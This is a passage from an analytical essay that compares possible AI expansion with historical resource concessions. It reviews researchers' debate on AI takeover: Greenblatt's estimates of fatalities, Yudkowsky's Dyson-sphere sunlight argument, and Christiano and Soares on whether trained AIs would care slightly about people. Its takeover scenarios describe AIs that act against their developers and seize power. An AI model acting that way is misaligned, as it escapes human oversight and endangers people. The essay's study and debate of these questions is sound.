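Companies have begun to test the first step. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips. The company wants to run data centers in orbit on solar energy (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It built the satellite with Planet, a satellite imaging company. The mission will test how the chips cope with radiation, extreme temperatures and launch forces of up to ten times gravity (Rojas, 2026, *Google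 tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The experiments will run for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*).

Four chips are far fewer than a data center uses, and people on Earth made the chips, the satellite and the rocket. At this stage, computing in orbit depends on Earth's industry even more than computing on the ground does, because nobody is there to replace a broken part. Machines that could also mine materials and make chips in space would support the leave-alone scenario much better, but the Google test doesn't attempt that.

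Maxwell (2026), in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*, notes that the technology industry faces growing opposition to data centers on Earth. Platt's robots moved to the asteroid belt partly to get away from regulations. If companies are drawn to orbit partly because nobody there can object, an AI that could ignore objections would have less reason to leave. It would go only if sunlight or materials were easier to get in space, and it would have to build its first rockets from materials mined on Earth.

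### From a governed AI to an unconstrained one

The comparison with concessions fits some stages of AI development much better than others. AI in 2026 resembles a company that needs local workers and a government's permission, so much of concession history applies to it, including how firms exploit weak governments and how workers can bargain. The table pairs four possible situations with their closest historical cases.

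| | Governments can stop the AI | Nobody can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI needs people** | United Fruit in Costa Rica: workers who could leave got schools and hospitals | Rubber in the Congo and the Putumayo: forced labor and mass death |
| **The AI does not need people** | Offshore oil in Equatorial Guinea: most people stayed, but shared little of the wealth | Sheep in Tierra del Fuego: people lost whatever land the companies could use |

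Tierra del Fuego, the case in the last cell, is the poorest match for an expanding AI. Nobody stopped the ranchers there for years, but Chile and Argentina had armies that could have, and the ranchers had to sell their wool to foreign buyers. The companies also wanted only grassland. An AI that needed nobody, answered to nobody and kept doubling would lack restraints that even the Sociedad Explotadora had, so the survival of some Selk'nam families gives little reason for optimism.

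Suppose only one of the limits disappeared. If an AI kept seeking more land but still needed workers and government permission, people could refuse it land or charge a high price. Some governments would sell anyway, as Chile did, so many people might be displaced, but others could see this happening and stop it. If an AI no longer needed workers but governments could still switch it off, people would lose bargaining power and perhaps their incomes, but most could probably stay where they were, as most people in Malabo did.

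Losing outside restraint looks worse than either of these. An AI that nobody could stop could treat the people it still needed as Abir did. It could also escape the other two limits, for example by making those people build the robots that would replace them. The limits in the Rudd Concession failed once Lobengula could no longer enforce them. A government that can still cut off an AI's electricity can limit how much land its machines take or require the AI to employ people.

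## Would an AI pay a small price to spare people?

If no government can stop an AI and no worker can refuse it, people's survival depends on what the AI is willing to give up for them. The best remaining reason to expect people to survive is that keeping them alive may take very few resources and cause very little delay, so an AI that cared about them even slightly might be willing to do it.

### How cheap it might be

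In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a scenario in which AIs act flagrantly against their developers' intentions and seize nearly all power. He accepts the atoms argument for AIs that have no reason at all to keep people alive. He thinks such AIs would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or consumed the biosphere for energy and materials.

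But Greenblatt also thinks the AIs could work around people without losing much. Doing so would probably slow their growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant ones out of reach. This happens over billions of years, however, and Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually have.

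How much AIs would have to give up to spare people depends on what they preserve. Keeping the Earth livable would take the most, though Greenblatt expects it to take less than a billionth of their resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while machines wrecked the planet outside would take less. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software might take a trillionth or less, but Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who would not accept it after thinking it over. So an AI with very little concern for people might keep them alive and still take everything they live on.

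### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt guesses there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. He therefore puts the chance that a small motive exists and is enough at about 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He also sees a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning more than one part in a thousand. A motive that large would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which changes the result only a little.

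Growing industry is only one of three ways he expects people to die:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

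Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%, so he expects roughly half of all people to die if AIs take over. He calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

How much an AI would have to give up to spare people matters mainly for the first row. An AI that is still fighting for control might kill people to improve its chances of winning, and a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources to spare them would hardly stop it.

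### Impatience, rivals and neglect

Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive might not be enough. The first is impatience. Suppose an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it waited. A month's delay would then reduce the total value by about 0.08%, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt answers that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from people. This is a good answer for a very impatient AI, but an AI that discounts by 1% a year would still get nearly all of the value after a takeover lasting several years.

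An AI could also lose more by delaying if it had rivals. If each AI's factories doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would end up about 6% smaller than a rival that didn't. If they doubled every month, as Binder thinks energy supply might, it would end up half the size. The AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by hurrying, but each would risk falling behind if it slowed down alone. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

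A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, an online discussion from 2024, adds that competition could gradually remove the motive to spare people. AIs that spend no resources on people would grow and copy themselves a little faster than those that spend some, and after many generations little concern for people might remain. AIs could prevent this by making binding agreements with one another, but only if they did so early.

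The third reason is neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on priorities that are very small, take few resources, and have little to do with their other work. An AI might sincerely prefer that people survive but never get around to arranging it. He thinks this is unlikely, because AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at handling small tasks.

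### The $77 that a billionaire keeps

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the best-known reply to the idea that an AI would spare us because doing so would take few of its resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm) would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit, giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, was then worth is about $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small.

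The figure is easy to check. Earth blocks a disc of radius *r* = 6,371 km, and by the time sunlight reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere of radius *d* = 149.6 million km. Earth's share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

But a gap of that size has to follow Earth around the Sun. If the AI left a fixed gap along the whole orbit, it would form a thin band around the sphere, with a share of

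*r*/*d* = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is about 94,000 times as much, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million.

Both calculations treat the Sun as a point. It is really about 109 times as wide as Earth, so a gap near the Sun must be much wider than Earth to let all of Earth's usual light through. The difference is large if the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance:

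| Gap in the collectors | Share of the light if the Sun were a point | Share with the real Sun and collectors at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | 1.4 parts in 100,000 |
| Fixed, along Earth's whole orbit | 4.3 parts in 100,000 | 7 parts in 1,000 |

At that distance, a fixed band of only 4 parts in 100,000 would give Earth less than 1% of its normal sunlight. Most of the light passing through a wider band would miss Earth, but the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. So Yudkowsky's figure is right as a minimum, but the AI would need extra equipment to lose so little sunlight.

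A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a repost of the essay, pointed out that the collectors would also give off heat. Their infrared could bring Earth about as much energy as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, doubling the heat that Earth absorbs would warm it by about 54 °C, more than enough to put the oceans at risk. The AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere or shield the planet for as long as people lived there.

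These extra losses to the AI are still small, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on their exact size. He calculates that eight billion people, at about 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Whether an AI would give up this much power depends on whether it wants people alive, not on the size of the solar system. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise grant that leaving people alone would take little from an AI, but say that it would still need a reason to do so.

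Some readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One noted that he had given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his wealth, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another suggested imagining that you own a company earning $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds it into one earning $170 billion. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Many people in his position would agree, since you are asking to keep something you already had. But they would agree because they care at least a little whether you starve, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that his argument is about AIs that do not care.

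### No concern and a little concern

Soares assumed that an AI was truly indifferent to people and concluded that it would use both the Sun and the living world. Christiano replied that the AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, so even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh that gain. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, which is less than people would spend on respecting gods they don't believe in or on treating fictional characters well.

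Soares answered that he had written only about AIs that don't care about people at all, and that whether AIs would care a little was a separate question. He was right to distinguish the two cases. The argument from concessions fails to do so, because its fourth premise says that an AI would "care little" about people, which could mean caring slightly or not at all.

Even slight concern can mean two things. Suppose an AI has resources *R*, and sparing people costs a fraction *c* of them. If every galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the last, sparing people costs it *cR*, so it does so only if it values their survival at more than *cR*. The richer it is, the more it has to care, which is why a little concern is not enough in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 3. But suppose instead that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, so that their value is the natural logarithm of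 *R*. The loss is then

ln *R* − ln(*R* − *cR*) = −ln(1 − *c*) ≈ *c*,

which is tiny however rich the AI becomes.

A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought the first kind of concern was more likely. A billionth of what an AI could reach might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The reader wrote that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

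Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that turned out to be. He said that people often have this kind of concern, and that he was not assuming each extra galaxy would be worth less than the last. Even a near-utilitarian, someone who judges acts mostly by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. An objection in another comment was that this describes people better than AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results.

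### Could training leave an AI slightly kind?

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* reprints a longer exchange between Christiano and Soares about where such concern would come from. Christiano's main evidence is that humans have it. We are the only clear example of a highly intelligent mind, and he thinks we would give much more than a millionth of our resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. Humans evolved this concern without anyone aiming for it, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for at least seeming kind. He also thinks that a mind with many jumbled preferences has many chances to end up with a slightly kind one, and that almost nothing in training would remove such a small preference.

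Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would probably teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. He also argues that there are many ways to care about a weaker creature's wishes, and that most of them would go badly for people. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes and let most people ruin themselves. It is also unclear whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

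Christiano answered that when people try to help someone who turns out to hate the help, they usually try something else. Noticing that people object to being murdered doesn't require solving deep problems in philosophy. This seems to be the better argument about killing, but it is weaker against Soares's other worry, that people might agree to one small change after another and end up in a situation they would never have chosen. Soares partly conceded, saying the exchange had moved him toward thinking there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep people around and warp them.

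Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, expected that an AI's idea of kindness would change as the AI became more intelligent. He thought it might decide that some improved version of a human deserved its kindness more than any existing person. Christiano replied that this was a claim about what people, too, would conclude if they thought for long enough, and that most people would doubt that claim.

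Other contributors thought that human kindness was a poor reason for hope. One wrote that humanity may spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting animals, but it spends far more on eating them. Another noted that people have often shown no kindness to those outside their own group. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why an AI that picked up a trace of kindness from people would not also pick up a trace of pleasure in power over others.

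One contributor argued for more optimism because the first very powerful AIs would probably be built on language models, which learn a good deal of human niceness from text and more from training that rewards helpful and harmless answers. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that such an AI might feel about humanity as people would feel about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want to let it die out, even though we would never have thought of creating it.

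Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of inference in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also part of their online supplement. They write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice, because it could act that way for many other reasons. Even if an AI behaved well in every test, it might not have the right kind of concern, or that concern might not last as the AI became far more capable.

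### How likely is even slight concern?

Some readers put the chance far below Greenblatt's 85%. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay put it at no more than 10–15%, and gave only about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with the right preferences. Another thought the chance of AIs being "actually nice" should be no more than about 25%, and personally favored a much lower figure.

In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, but a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to do so. The trade could be with aliens who might one day reward an AI for having kept its makers alive. It could also be acausal, meaning that an AI does something for beings it can never contact because it expects them to do something for it in return. For the 75% estimate, he assumed that the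 AI takes such trades seriously and that nobody offers more for a different outcome.

If these two chances were independent, at least one of the motives would exist with a probability of

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 84%,

which is almost exactly his original 85%. Greenblatt says they are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the sum suggests that much of his optimism depends on payment from strangers and not on kindness. Critics of the trade argument point out that some strangers might prefer to buy stored copies of people or a well-kept zoo. Greenblatt had also become gloomier about industrial growth. He now thought there was a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity, or do something about as bad to them, and perhaps a 25% chance of something close to extinction.

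### Cheap help around concessions

The oil companies in Equatorial Guinea had a compound that could have powered the whole country, but they left the people outside with power cuts. They didn't have to dislike those people to do this, and it is an example of the neglect that Greenblatt describes. Supplying everyone else would have required power lines and the government's cooperation, so it would not have been free, but the companies were extremely rich and the country was small.

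An AI might not repeat the companies' neglect. A company manager has limited time and can say that providing electricity is the government's job. A very capable AI could assign some of its copies to look after people using a tiny share of its resources, and if it had taken control of everything, there would be no government to leave the job to. The companies' neglect shows that a low cost isn't enough to make someone help, but we can't infer from it what an AI with a little concern and almost unlimited attention would do.

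By contrast, the campaign against the Congo Free State helped to end Leopold's rule, even though most of its supporters in Britain had nothing to gain from it and probably gave up little for it. But the campaign worked through governments, which an unconstrained AI could ignore. The AI itself would therefore have to care about people, unless Greenblatt's aliens exist and would pay it to spare them. The campaign also took years, and millions of people may have died before it succeeded. An AI that reacted as slowly could use up much of the Earth before its concern had any effect.

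The Salesian mission on Dawson Island is the closest match in this history to Greenblatt's shelters. The missionaries cared about the Selk'nam far more than slightly, yet most of the people they took in died, many of tuberculosis. A superintelligence would understand infectious disease much better than the Salesians did, but it could still repeat their other mistake of deciding for people what saving them meant.

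The managers, campaigners and missionaries were all human. They could ignore other people's suffering or act on it, but they were capable of sympathy without being trained to feel it. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether training would give an AI even a trace of sympathy, and no case in the history of concessions could settle that disagreement.
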